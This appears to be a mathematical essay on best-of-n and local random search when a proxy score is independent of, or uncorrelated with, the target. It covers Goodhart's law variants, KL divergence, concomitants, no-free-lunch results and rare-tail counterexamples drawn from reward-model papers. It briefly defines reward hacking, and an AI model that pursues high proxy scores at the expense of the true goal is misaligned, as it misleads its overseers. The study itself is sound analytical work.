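# Random search on a proxy that is uncorrelated with the target

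## Proxy, target and random search

A proxy is a score that stands in for something harder to measure, called the target. Companies that build language models, for example, want helpful and accurate answers, but careful human checking is slow and expensive. They therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and optimise its predictions instead. OpenAI describes this practice in a post on the mathematics behind it. Anyone who optimises a proxy hopes that the target will rise with it. Most writing on the subject concerns proxies that track the target at first but stop doing so as they are optimised harder. In a simpler case, the proxy carries little or no information about the target from the outset. Optimising it may then leave the target unchanged or lower it, depending on details that a very small example can show.

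In this task, each candidate is a string of ones and zeros that records 100 tosses of a fair coin. The proxy, U, is the number of ones in the first 50 places, and the target, V, is the number in the last 50. Each count averages 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The base distribution is the distribution that candidates come from before any selection. Here it gives all 2^100 strings the same probability.

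Random search, also known as best-of-n, draws n strings independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It breaks ties at random and does not use the target to choose.

Local random search starts from one string, repeatedly flips a randomly chosen bit, and keeps each flip unless it lowers the proxy score. This well-studied procedure is called randomised local search, and *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) and *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) both define it this way, starting from a random string. *Iterated Local Search with Linkage Learning* (2024) uses a stricter rule, which keeps a flip only if it raises the score. It tries the bits in a random order and stops once no single flip helps. In the bit-string task, flips in the last 50 places never change the score, so the first rule keeps all of them and the strict rule keeps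 none.

The task is artificial, but it draws on a long-established benchmark. Its proxy is half of OneMax, the function that counts the ones in a string. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) calls OneMax possibly the best-studied benchmark in the theory of randomised search.

### How hard the search pushes

Optimisation pressure is the strength of selection on the proxy. The simplest measure is n, the number of draws. Another is log2 n, measured in bits, so each doubling of n adds one bit. With n = 1,000, random search applies just under 10 bits. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* quotes Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, using "bits" in this way.

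This usage is close to an older definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measures the result, whereas Garrabrant counts the draws. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky takes the probability that a random draw does at least as well as the outcome achieved, then takes log2 of its reciprocal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes two bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. In the bit-string task, a fair draw has 36 or more ones in its first half about 13 times in 10,000, so a score of 36 is worth 9.6 bits. A score of 36 is also the most likely result of best-of-1,000, so the two ways of counting nearly agree.

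Bits in Yudkowsky's sense are always measured relative to a base distribution. If each coin came up one with probability 0.7, a score of 36 would be an ordinary result, worth a little over one bit. The definition of the bit-string task fixes the base distribution. Choosing one is harder in other settings, and *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* raises the difficulty of defining the space of possible states.

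The third measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution of candidates after selection with the base distribution. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection has changed its probability, then average those logarithms over the outcomes that selection actually produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. The usual formula for best-of-n is

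KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) simplifies the derivation by replacing each candidate's proxy score with its percentile u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. The percentile of a single random draw is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability u^n, so the percentile of the best draw has density n·u^(n−1). Since the density before selection was 1, the log of the density ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u under the new density is −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

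The KL divergence for best-of-n is less than ln n because best-of-n selects a little less strictly than keeping only the top 1/n of the base distribution. For n = 1,000, keeping only the top thousandth would give ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 gives about one nat less because, with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, none of its draws lands in the top thousandth and the best one falls below it.

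*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be much smaller. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also shows that the formula is nearly exact when no two outputs have the same score and the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat.

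With 2^100 possible strings, repeated samples are not a concern, but ties are, because the proxy has only 51 possible values. For n = 1,000, direct calculation gives a divergence of 5.84 nats, compared with 5.91 from the formula. This gap is negligible but would widen at very large n, because the true divergence cannot exceed 50 ln 2 (about 35 nats), its value when the first 50 bits are all fixed at one.

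### Why theorists use random search

Random search uses only the order of the proxy's scores. It doesn't need a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the candidate would raise the score fastest, so it works as well on coin tosses or sentences as on smooth functions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) notes that rescaling the score doesn't affect the method as long as it preserves the ranking. For example, replacing the count of ones by its cube wouldn't change any choice.

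Another attraction of random search is that one can calculate exactly what it does, without simulation. Let F(u) be the probability that a single draw scores u or less. All n draws score u or less with probability F(u)^n, so if scores are whole numbers, the highest score is exactly u with probability F(u)^n − F(u − 1)^n. Beirami and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for the outputs of a language model. In the bit-string task with n = 1,000, the formula above gives a winning proxy score of 35, 36 or 37 in 82% of runs, with an average of 36.3.

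When the distributions are unknown, one batch of N candidates is enough to estimate the expected target under best-of-n for every n up to N. Suppose someone has ranked the candidates by proxy score and measured the target on each. The candidate ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of all possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the target values by these fractions and summing them gives the estimate. OpenAI recommends an estimator of this type over running the whole selection repeatedly.

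Random search is a weak optimiser because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws. In the bit-string task, a perfect proxy score of 50 ones out of 50 would take about 10^15 draws on average. Local random search reaches that score from a random start in roughly 380 attempted flips, since it only has to try each of the 25 or so zeros in the first half once. Garrabrant himself doubted that sampling is a good model of most forms of optimisation, especially gradient descent. Results about random search are therefore exact for one kind of optimiser, and applying any of them to another kind requires a separate argument.

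### Correlation and independence

Two quantities are uncorrelated over the base distribution when the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so the best straight-line prediction of one from the other is flat. They are independent when knowing one leaves every probability about the other unchanged. Independence implies zero correlation (as long as the averages exist), but the converse is false. In the bit-string task, the proxy and the target depend on separate coin tosses, so they are independent.

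### Goodhart's law

The standard name for trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events. The popular version holds that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. ("Target" there means the thing people aim at, which in the vocabulary of this subject is the proxy.)

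*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, and Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates all of them with height and basketball.

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is only 6 feet 3.
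- Extremal: very high proxy scores may lie where the familiar relationship no longer holds, as with Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the proxy, like the aspiring professional who lies about his height.

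Random search only chooses among candidates that the base distribution supplies, without altering them, and the toy tasks involve no second party. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional and extremal variants need only selection, while the causal variant needs an intervention. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant uses this difference to test for the causal variant, because its effect disappears when one only samples a world with a high proxy value. So only the regressional and extremal variants could apply to best-of-n. Local random search is less clear-cut because it edits its string bit by bit, and one could reasonably call each edit a small intervention.

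These categories describe how a proxy fails, but not how badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Whether it counts as harmful depends on what the outcome is compared with, and the literature does not always use the same comparison.

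### Three baselines for a loss

Suppose that a search on the bit-string task ends with 25 ones in the target half. This is no worse than a random draw from the base distribution, which also averages 25. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same comparison for AI systems, with an existing policy (a rule for choosing actions) as the base distribution, because if optimising the proxy does worse than the existing policy, the designer might as well have kept that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold. Reward hacking is the AI field's term for getting high scores at the expense of the true goal, and formal definitions of it depend heavily on where such a threshold lies.

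Using the starting state as the baseline leads to a different conclusion. If a local search starts from a string with 40 ones in the target half and finishes at 25, it has lost 15 points of value, even though the result is no worse than chance. This baseline applies only to searches that modify an existing state, so it doesn't apply to best-of-n. It is often the natural baseline in practice, because people rarely start optimising from a random state.

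The third baseline is the best attainable target value, which is 50 in this task. The search falls 25 points short of it, but so does a random draw, and so would any method that ignores the target. This shortfall is a missed opportunity, which can occur even if the proxy did no damage.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) examines when optimising a proxy must bring true utility below some value u. It does not specify u, which could be set at any of the three levels. For the search that ended at 25, the loss is 0, 15 or 25 points, depending on the level chosen.

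## What random search does when proxy and target are independent

If the proxy and the target are independent, random search has no effect on the target. The candidate with the highest proxy score has a target value with the same distribution as a single random draw, whether the search samples 10 candidates or 10 million.

To see why, imagine generating the n candidates in two stages. The first stage draws all n proxy scores and picks the winner, breaking any tie at random. The second stage draws the n target values. Independence means that nothing from the first stage affects the second, so every candidate's target value still follows the base distribution, and the winner's is no exception. In symbols,

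P(winner's target ≤ v) = Σ P(draw i wins) × P(V ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v),

because the chances of winning add up to one.

This proof doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution, so it holds for heavy-tailed and skewed ones too. The target's whole distribution stays the same, not just its average, so a disastrously low target value is no more or less likely than before. The same holds for any selection rule that ignores the target, such as keeping the candidate with the lowest proxy score or stopping at the first proxy score above 35.

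In the bit-string task, best-of-1,000 produces a distribution of strings with a KL divergence of 5.84 nats from the base distribution. All of that divergence comes from the first 50 bits, because the last 50 are still fair coin tosses given the first 50. A large divergence therefore shows that selection has changed the distribution of candidates, but not necessarily their target values.

### The concomitant of the maximum

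Statisticians call the winner's target value a concomitant. When one sorts a list of pairs by their first members, the second member of each pair is the concomitant of the first, so the winner's target is the concomitant of the highest proxy score. Yang (1977), in *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics*, studied its distribution at every rank and applied the results to predictions in a round-robin tournament. For the top rank, the density of the winner's target at v is

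∫ f(v | u) g(u) du,

where g is the density of the highest of n proxy scores and f(v | u) is the density of the target among candidates that score u. Under independence f(v | u) is just f(v), which comes out of the integral, and the rest integrates to one. In every other case, raising n shifts the weight towards high values of u, so the outcome depends on what the target looks like among high-scoring candidates.

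The integral has a simple answer when the proxy and the target follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their means. The target can then be written as

V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) W,

where W is a standard normal variable independent of U. Selection on U raises the first term and leaves W alone, so the expected gain in the target is ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

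| Correlation ρ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 1 (searching on the target itself) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

*Expected gain in the target, in standard deviations, under a bivariate normal distribution.*

A weak correlation helps random search very little, because the expected maximum grows so slowly with the number of draws. With ρ = 0.1, raising the target by one standard deviation would require a proxy score ten standard deviations above the mean, which would take nearly 10^23 draws. Searching on the target directly would take only four. The formula also applies to negative correlations: at ρ = −0.1, the target would fall by 0.32 standard deviations over 1,000 draws. Under a bivariate normal distribution, zero correlation implies independence, so independence is the exact boundary between gain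 and loss.

Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer used concomitants to analyse evolution strategies, which are search methods that generate random variations on a solution and keep those with the best scores. In their problem the scores are noisy, so the search sees each candidate's true value plus a random error. If the noise strength ϑ is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true values, the correlation between score and true value is

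ρ = 1/√(1 + ϑ²).

When the error varies as much as the true values do (ϑ = 1), the correlation between proxy and target is still 0.71. It falls to 0.1 only when the error is about ten times as large. The proxy and target approach independence as the error grows without bound relative to the true values.

### Results for the bit-string task

In the bit-string task, the winning proxy score averages about 30 for n = 10, 34 for n = 100 and 36 for n = 1,000. The winner's target score averages 25 for all three, with a standard deviation of 3.5, the same as before selection. About 10% of searches end with a target score of 20 or less, about the same share as for single random draws.

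The average gap between proxy and target is therefore 5 points, then 9, then 11. The gap comes entirely from the rise in the proxy, since the target's curve is flat when plotted against n. Someone who expected the target to follow the proxy could easily mistake the widening gap for damage to the target.

The target can also improve while the gap widens. In the table above, selecting on a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 at n = 1,000 raises the proxy by 3.24 standard deviations and the target by 1.62, which leaves a gap of 1.62. Selection has done harm only if the target ends up below its own baseline, however large the gap.

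Searching on the proxy forgoes the gain from searching on something better. The two halves of the string are interchangeable, so selecting the best of 1,000 draws by the target would have raised the target by about 11 points, to about 36, and left the proxy at 25. Selecting on the proxy instead wastes the effort of drawing and scoring 999 extra strings.

One compromise is to shortlist candidates using the proxy, which is easier to measure, then measure the target on the shortlist and keep the best candidate. *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics* (Nagaraja and David, 1994) analyses the highest target value among the k candidates with the highest proxy scores. When the proxy and target are independent, this shortlist is no better than k candidates picked at random. If someone draws 1,000 strings, shortlists the ten with the most ones in the first half and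 keeps the one with the most ones in the second half, its target value averages about 30. They would get the same average by drawing only ten strings and measuring the target on all of them.

### What a single run looks like

The flat average hides a good deal of movement within any one search. Suppose someone draws the 1,000 strings one at a time and records the target value of the best string so far. To settle ties in the proxy, give each string a random number when it arrives and let the higher number win. Each of the first i strings is then equally likely to be the best of them, so the i-th string sets a new record with probability 1/i. The expected number of records in 1,000 draws is

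1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5,

counting the first string, which is always a record.

The leading string's target value changes only when a new string sets a record on the proxy, and each new value is a fresh draw from the target's base distribution. A graph of this value therefore has seven or eight flat steps, at heights in no particular order. The steps get longer as records become rarer, and in half of all runs the value doesn't change during the last 500 draws. The final value is as random as the earlier ones, though a long flat stretch at the end can look as if the search has settled.

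The difference between the target values of the first and last leaders has a standard deviation of 5 points. The target finishes at least 5 points below where it started in about 18% of runs, and at least 5 points above in another 18%. Because the proxy only rises during a run, nearly one run in five shows a rising proxy and a substantially lower target. This could be mistaken for the effect of a harmful proxy, although the proxy had nothing to do with the fall.

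Repeating the search solves this problem. Over 100 independent runs, the average target value has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so a real loss of a few points would be easy to see. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Under the normal formula, a correlation of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.32 standard deviations at n = 1,000, which is twice its standard error after about 40 runs.

### The symmetry argument

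A comment on the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives another argument that optimising an unrelated proxy is harmless, without mentioning independence. It addresses a strong reading of Goodhart's law, on which optimising X makes Y lower than it would be if nobody optimised either. The commenter objects that this can't hold for an arbitrary Y. Let X be the number of paperclips and Y the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses. If optimising X lowered Y, it would raise 1 − Y. But 1 − Y is just as arbitrary as Y, so by the same law it should fall too.

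If the expected value of Y changes, the expected value of 1 − Y changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Optimising a proxy therefore can't lower the expected value of every other quantity. This doesn't show that the expected value of a particular Y stays the same, since optimising X could lower Y and raise 1 − Y. Showing that requires a further assumption, and either of two would be enough.

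One is the assumption that, for all we know, the target is as likely to be 1 − Y as Y. The expected change is then zero when averaged over the possible targets, although optimising X may push half of them up a long way and the other half down. The model in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* satisfies this assumption because it draws each outcome's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and one minus such a reward has the same distribution. In the post's simplest example, an agent chooses between candy, chocolate and a hug. If it picks the outcome with the highest reward, it gets 3/4 on average. A bystander whose rewards are drawn from the same distribution, independently of the agent's, would average 1/2 from the agent's choice, the same as from a random one. According to the post, rewards in realistic tasks are unlikely to be independent in this way.

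The other assumption, which concerns a single, known target, is that replacing the target with its opposite while keeping the proxy fixed doesn't change the base distribution. In the bit-string task, swapping ones and zeros in the last 50 places does this. The swap turns V into 50 − V, doesn't change the proxy, and leaves every string as likely as before. After selection, V and 50 − V therefore have the same average, which must be 25.

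This kind of symmetry guarantees only that the target's average stays the same. Suppose a fair coin, tossed separately for each string, decides whether the target equals the proxy U or its opposite, 50 − U. The symmetry holds, so the target still averages 25 after best-of-1,000, but individual searches now end near 36 or near 14, and hardly ever near 25. Independence rules out this change because it means that selecting on the proxy leaves the target's whole distribution the same. This is true even for targets with no symmetry, such as one that is 1 if the last ten bits are all ones and 0 otherwise. That target is 0 far more often than 1, yet random search on the first 50 bits leaves its average at exactly 1 in 1,024.

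The commenter doesn't extend the argument to targets that people care about. The number of happy people, for instance, would probably fall, because the world is already arranged to keep it high. Another reply in the thread adds that a target may become harder to attain even if it doesn't fall. Neither effect can occur when the search draws each candidate independently from a fixed base distribution, because it has no earlier state to disturb and uses up nothing the target needs.

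### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem (Wolpert and Macready, 1997, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*) extends the averaging from a pair of opposite targets to every possible target. It assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of values. An algorithm chooses each candidate based on the candidates and values it has already seen, and never evaluates the same one twice. Averaged over all functions from candidates to values, the probability of producing a given sequence of values in a given number of evaluations is the same for every algorithm. Every algorithm therefore has the same average performance on any measure that depends only on those values.

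This holds even for algorithms that seem designed to fail. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a hill-descending algorithm with a hill-ascending one when the aim is to find low values. The hill-descender loses on as many functions as it wins, if wins and losses are weighted by size.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* lists the 16 ways of assigning a value of 0 or 1 to each of the four two-bit strings. Suppose each assignment is a possible target, and we use a proxy to choose one of the strings. Whichever string we choose, eight of the targets give it a 1 and eight give it a 0, so averaged over all 16 targets, it scores the same as a string chosen at random.

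The theorem also shows that, over the full set of functions, measuring the target wouldn't help the search decide where to look next. Suppose a search has measured the target on three of the four strings and found 0, 0 and 1. Two of the 16 functions fit these results. One gives the remaining string a 0 and the other gives it a 1, so the results don't help predict its value. Measuring the target still helps in choosing among the strings already seen, which is all that best-of-n on the target does.

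The no-free-lunch theorem averages over targets, so it doesn't show that any particular proxy is harmless for any particular target. The independence result instead holds the target fixed and treats the candidates as random. One of the 16 targets gives a 0 to the proxy's choice and a 1 to the other three strings, so for that target the proxy makes the worst possible choice. The average also includes the opposite case, in which the proxy picks the only good string. Wolpert and Macready point out that two algorithms can have equal averages even if one beats the other badly on a few functions and loses to it narrowly on many more. Wolpert also stresses that the uniform distribution over functions is a tool for proving results and isn't meant to describe real problems.

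The target in the bit-string task is far from typical of all functions. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem, in which all algorithms perform equally over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. That is, shuffling the values of any function in the set among the candidates always gives another function in the set. A set of functions with a limit on steepness is not closed in this way. Flipping one bit changes the bit-string target by at most 1, though its values run from 0 to 50, and most shuffles would put very different values on neighbouring strings.

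Structure of this sort greatly speeds up a search that uses the target. If the target's values were shuffled among all 2^100 strings, any search that never repeats a string would need about 10^15 evaluations on average to find one with a perfect target value, according to a formula from Igel and Toussaint. With the values in their proper places, local random search needs only a few hundred attempted flips, just as it does on the proxy. A random search that uses only the first 50 bits leaves the target's distribution unchanged in the unshuffled task, because its effect on the target depends on how the target relates to the proxy, not on how smooth the target is.

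The version of the theorem closest to the independence result averages only over shuffles. Wolpert and Macready note that every algorithm still does equally well when one fixes a list of values and averages over all the ways of assigning them to candidates. For a proxy, this means holding the proxy scores fixed and shuffling the target values. Across the shuffles, the winner's target value is a random pick from the list, because the selection took no account of the target. In any single shuffle, however, the candidate with the highest proxy score has one fixed target value, which may be good or bad by luck, and a search thorough enough to find that candidate every time will get that value every time.

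The no-free-lunch theorem also applies more narrowly than the two-stage proof for independent quantities, which works with continuous distributions, including the normal. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems exist for functions of a real number, except in a few extreme cases. Even on finite sets, Igel and Toussaint show that a randomly chosen distribution over functions has zero probability of meeting the theorem's conditions.

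Wolpert and Macready argue that the existence of structure in real problems doesn't justify any particular search algorithm. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. In their account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces. The same reasoning applies to the choice of a proxy. The fact that a target has structure is no reason to think that a given proxy tracks it, and a proxy that looks sensible may be as uninformative about the target as the first 50 coin tosses are about the last 50.

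## Why zero correlation does not guarantee a harmless proxy

Independence is a strong requirement and hard to verify. People who assess a proxy more often compute its correlation with the target over a sample of ordinary candidates. Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line trend, so the relationship may still be a curve that rises over part of the proxy's range and falls over the rest. Random search selects candidates with high proxy values, where the curve may be far from its average.

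Suppose the proxy U is a standard normal variable and the target is V = −U². The proxy determines the target completely, yet the covariance is

E[UV] − E[U]·E[V] = −E[U³] − 0 = 0,

because the cubes of positive and negative scores cancel. A random draw has an expected target of −1. Under random search, the expected square of the winning score is the square of its mean plus its variance. For n = 1,000 that is 3.24² + 0.12, or about 10.6, so the expected target falls to −10.6. It is already down to −2.7 with 10 draws and −6.5 with 100.

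If the target is +U² instead, the correlation is still zero, but the same search raises the expected target from 1 to 10.6. So zero correlation doesn't determine whether the search raises or lowers the target. With V = −U², the target rises with the proxy when the proxy is negative and falls when it is positive. Both halves count equally in the covariance, but the best of 1,000 draws is negative only if all 1,000 are, which has probability 1 in 2^1,000.

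### The target among high scorers

The effect of random search on the average target depends on E[V | U = u], the expected target among candidates with proxy score u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express it in percentiles of the proxy. Let T(p) be the average target among candidates at percentile p, with p running from 0 to 1. The expected target under best-of-n is then

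∫ T(p) · n·p^(n−1) dp.

The factor n·p^(n−1) is the density of the winner's percentile. With 64 draws, the winner has a nearly 50% chance of being above the 99th percentile, and with 1,000 draws it has a 50% chance of being above the 99.93rd.

For n = 2 the weight is 2p, a straight line, so the expected target changes by exactly twice the covariance between the target and the proxy's percentile. When V = −U² this covariance is zero, and the target still averages −1 for the best of two draws. With three draws, the average falls to −1.28. Larger values of n put more and more weight on the highest proxy percentiles, where the covariance gives little information about the target.

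Gui and colleagues also work out the effect of one more draw. It changes the result only if it beats the current leader, which moves the winner to a higher percentile. The probability that this move crosses a given percentile p is p^n(1 − p), since the first n draws must all fall below p and the new one above it. This probability is largest at p = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 1,000 draws to 1,001 depends mostly on how T(p) changes around the top thousandth. They use this to prove that the graph of the expected target against n has no more turning points than T(p). If T(p) rises throughout, more draws never lower the expected target. If T(p) has a single peak, the expected target can rise and then fall, but it can't rise again.

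### The exact condition for neutrality

Random search leaves the expected target value unchanged for every n if and only if E[V | U = u] is constant, meaning that candidates have the same average target value at every proxy score. The "if" direction follows by the same argument as for independent quantities.

Conversely, suppose the proxy has no ties and the expected target stays at its base value μ for every n. Then T(p) − μ integrates to zero when multiplied by any nonnegative integer power of p. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function, so T(p) − μ must be zero at almost every percentile.

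Statisticians call this condition mean independence. It is weaker than independence and stronger than zero correlation. The coin-toss target from the symmetry argument, which equals either U or 50 − U, is mean independent of the proxy but not fully independent of it.

It is also easy to check the wrong conditional expectation. The result of a search that selects on the proxy U depends on E[V | U = u], the average target value at each score, and this can vary even when E[U | V = v], the average score at each target value, is constant. Suppose half of all candidates are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). Proxy scores are normally distributed with mean zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 among the good candidates and 2 among the bad ones. Both groups have the same average score, so the correlation is zero. But two-thirds of candidates with a score of 0 are good, compared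 with 31% at a score of 2 and about 0.5% at a score of 4. The highest-scoring of 1,000 random candidates is good in only about 3 runs in 100,000.

Gui and colleagues prove a related result for a proxy that equals the target plus a normal error whose spread depends on the target. As n grows, the winner's target approaches the value at which the spread is greatest, even if that is the worst value available. A wide spread produces extreme scores far more often than a modest advantage in the target does. In one of their simulations where the target fell, the proxy's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders candidates overall, was still 0.828. (If the error is independent of the target, normal errors do no such harm, though heavy-tailed ones can undo the gains from selection.)

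A proxy that is uncorrelated with the target in one population may also be correlated with it in another. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a measure equal to the product of a goal and a random factor. If the factor averages zero and is independent of the goal, the measure and the goal are uncorrelated over all states. But if someone else has already selected states in which the factor is high, the measure is positively correlated with the goal among those states. Filtering candidates before the search can therefore make an uncorrelated proxy informative, or harmful if the filter favours low values of the factor.

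### A rare kind of candidate

With V = −U², the target falls as the proxy rises throughout the upper half of the proxy's range, and a scatter plot of a few dozen candidates would reveal this. The problem is harder to detect when an ordinary, useful proxy has one rare exception.

Suppose that 999 candidates in 1,000 are ordinary, with U and V both standard normal and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The remaining one in 1,000 has U = 10 and V = −50. Over the whole base distribution,

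- E[UV] = 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 10 × (−50) = 0.4995 − 0.5 = −0.0005
- E[U] = 0.001 × 10 = 0.01
- E[V] = 0.001 × (−50) = −0.05

The covariance is −0.0005 − (0.01 × −0.05), which is exactly zero.

Ordinary candidates almost never score above 10, so a rare candidate wins whenever one is present. If none is present, the winner's expected target is 0.5m, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Overall, the expected target is

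0.999^n × 0.5m − 50 × (1 − 0.999^n).

| n | Chance that no rare candidate appears | Expected target if none appears | Expected target overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 1.25 | −3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 1.62 | −31 |

*Random search when one candidate in 1,000 has a very high proxy score and a very low target.*

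The expected target value peaks at six draws. From 20 draws onwards it is lower than for a single random draw, and it approaches −50 as the number of draws, n, grows. The proxy score rises throughout. The benefit of extra draws grows very slowly, while the chance of drawing a rare candidate at first grows almost in proportion to n.

Reversing the sign of every target value gives the opposite pattern. Ordinary candidates now get worse as the proxy rises, but one in 1,000 has a very high target value. The correlation is still zero, and the expected target drops from 0.05 to −0.33 at five draws before climbing to 31 at 1,000. Someone who stopped after five or ten draws would miss the later gain.

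Suppose someone tests the original, harmful proxy on 300 random candidates before using it. The sample contains no rare candidate with probability 0.999^300, or 74%. The measured correlation will then be close to 0.5, give or take about 0.04, and the proxy will look useful. If exactly one rare candidate turns up, it lowers the measured correlation to about −0.3, and the tester may well discard it as an outlier. The true value of zero is an average over samples of both kinds, and few tests of this size would come near it. A sample needs about 3,000 candidates to have a 95% chance of including at least one rare candidate.

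Measuring the effect of selection directly on the same sample doesn't solve the problem. A sample of 300 with no rare candidates would give an estimate of about 1.25 for the expected target under best-of-100, but the true value is −3.6. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise warn that ordinary tests can miss nonlinear behaviour that appears only after deployment.

Gui and colleagues give a general bound on how long such a defect can stay hidden. Suppose two target curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of proxy percentiles, and all target values lie within a range of width R. Then the expected targets under best-of-n differ by at most

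R × (1 − (1 − δ)^n).

For δ = 1/1,000, the bound is 0.5% of the range at n = 5 and 63% at n = 1,000. A defect in the top thousandth has little effect until the number of draws approaches 1,000, and a finite sample cannot guarantee safety for more draws than it contains. How often real proxies have such defects is an empirical question. In these researchers' audits of reward models, tail failures were rare and all occurred in code generation.

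Zero correlation did not prevent the collapse in this example, but it did not cause it either. The numbers were chosen carefully to make the correlation exactly zero, and the collapse does not depend on that choice. If the rare candidates had a target of −5 instead of −50, the correlation would be 0.42, which many people would consider respectable. The best of 1,000 draws would still have an expected target of −2.6, far below that of a random draw.

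### Two finite models from 2026

Two papers from 2026 show the same thing using examples with few enough possible outputs to check by hand, though neither uses an uncorrelated proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares ways of optimising a language model's behaviour against an imperfect score, using an example with five outputs and two alternative proxies.

| Output | Base probability | Target | Proxy A | Proxy B |
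|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

*The five outputs in Wahi's model.*

A random draw has an expected target value of 0.3085. Proxy A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but scores the rare outputs d and e far too high. The formula for the highest of n scores gives each output's chance of being selected, which for output c under proxy A is 0.96^n − 0.80^n. The expected target value is the average of the five target values weighted by these chances. It rises to about 0.680 at eight draws, when c is usually selected, then falls as d and later e are selected more often. It drops below 0.3085 at 87 draws and approaches 0.100, the target value of e.

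Proxy B scores output a too highly, which is worthless and makes up half of the base distribution. The expected target falls immediately, to 0.18 with two draws and 0.10 with three, and is close to zero in larger searches. Almost any test would reveal this error because the output is common. With an error in a rare output, the target could improve for a while before declining.

The correlations are about +0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B. The negative correlation is a good reason to distrust B. A's correlation accurately describes ordinary outputs, but it is useless for predicting the result of 1,000 draws because outputs d and e together make up only 4% of the base distribution and so hardly affect it.

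*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar result with three outputs. Two are common, with a base probability of 0.49 each, and users find them acceptable with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a base probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the rare output, and gives scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The rare output therefore scores highest, although it is the least acceptable. Gans notes that the proxy still has a positive covariance with acceptability, and the correlation is about 0.88.

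His optimiser multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential function of its score, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is an idealised form of training a model on human feedback, not random search. As the optimisation gets stronger, nearly all the probability moves to the rare output, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

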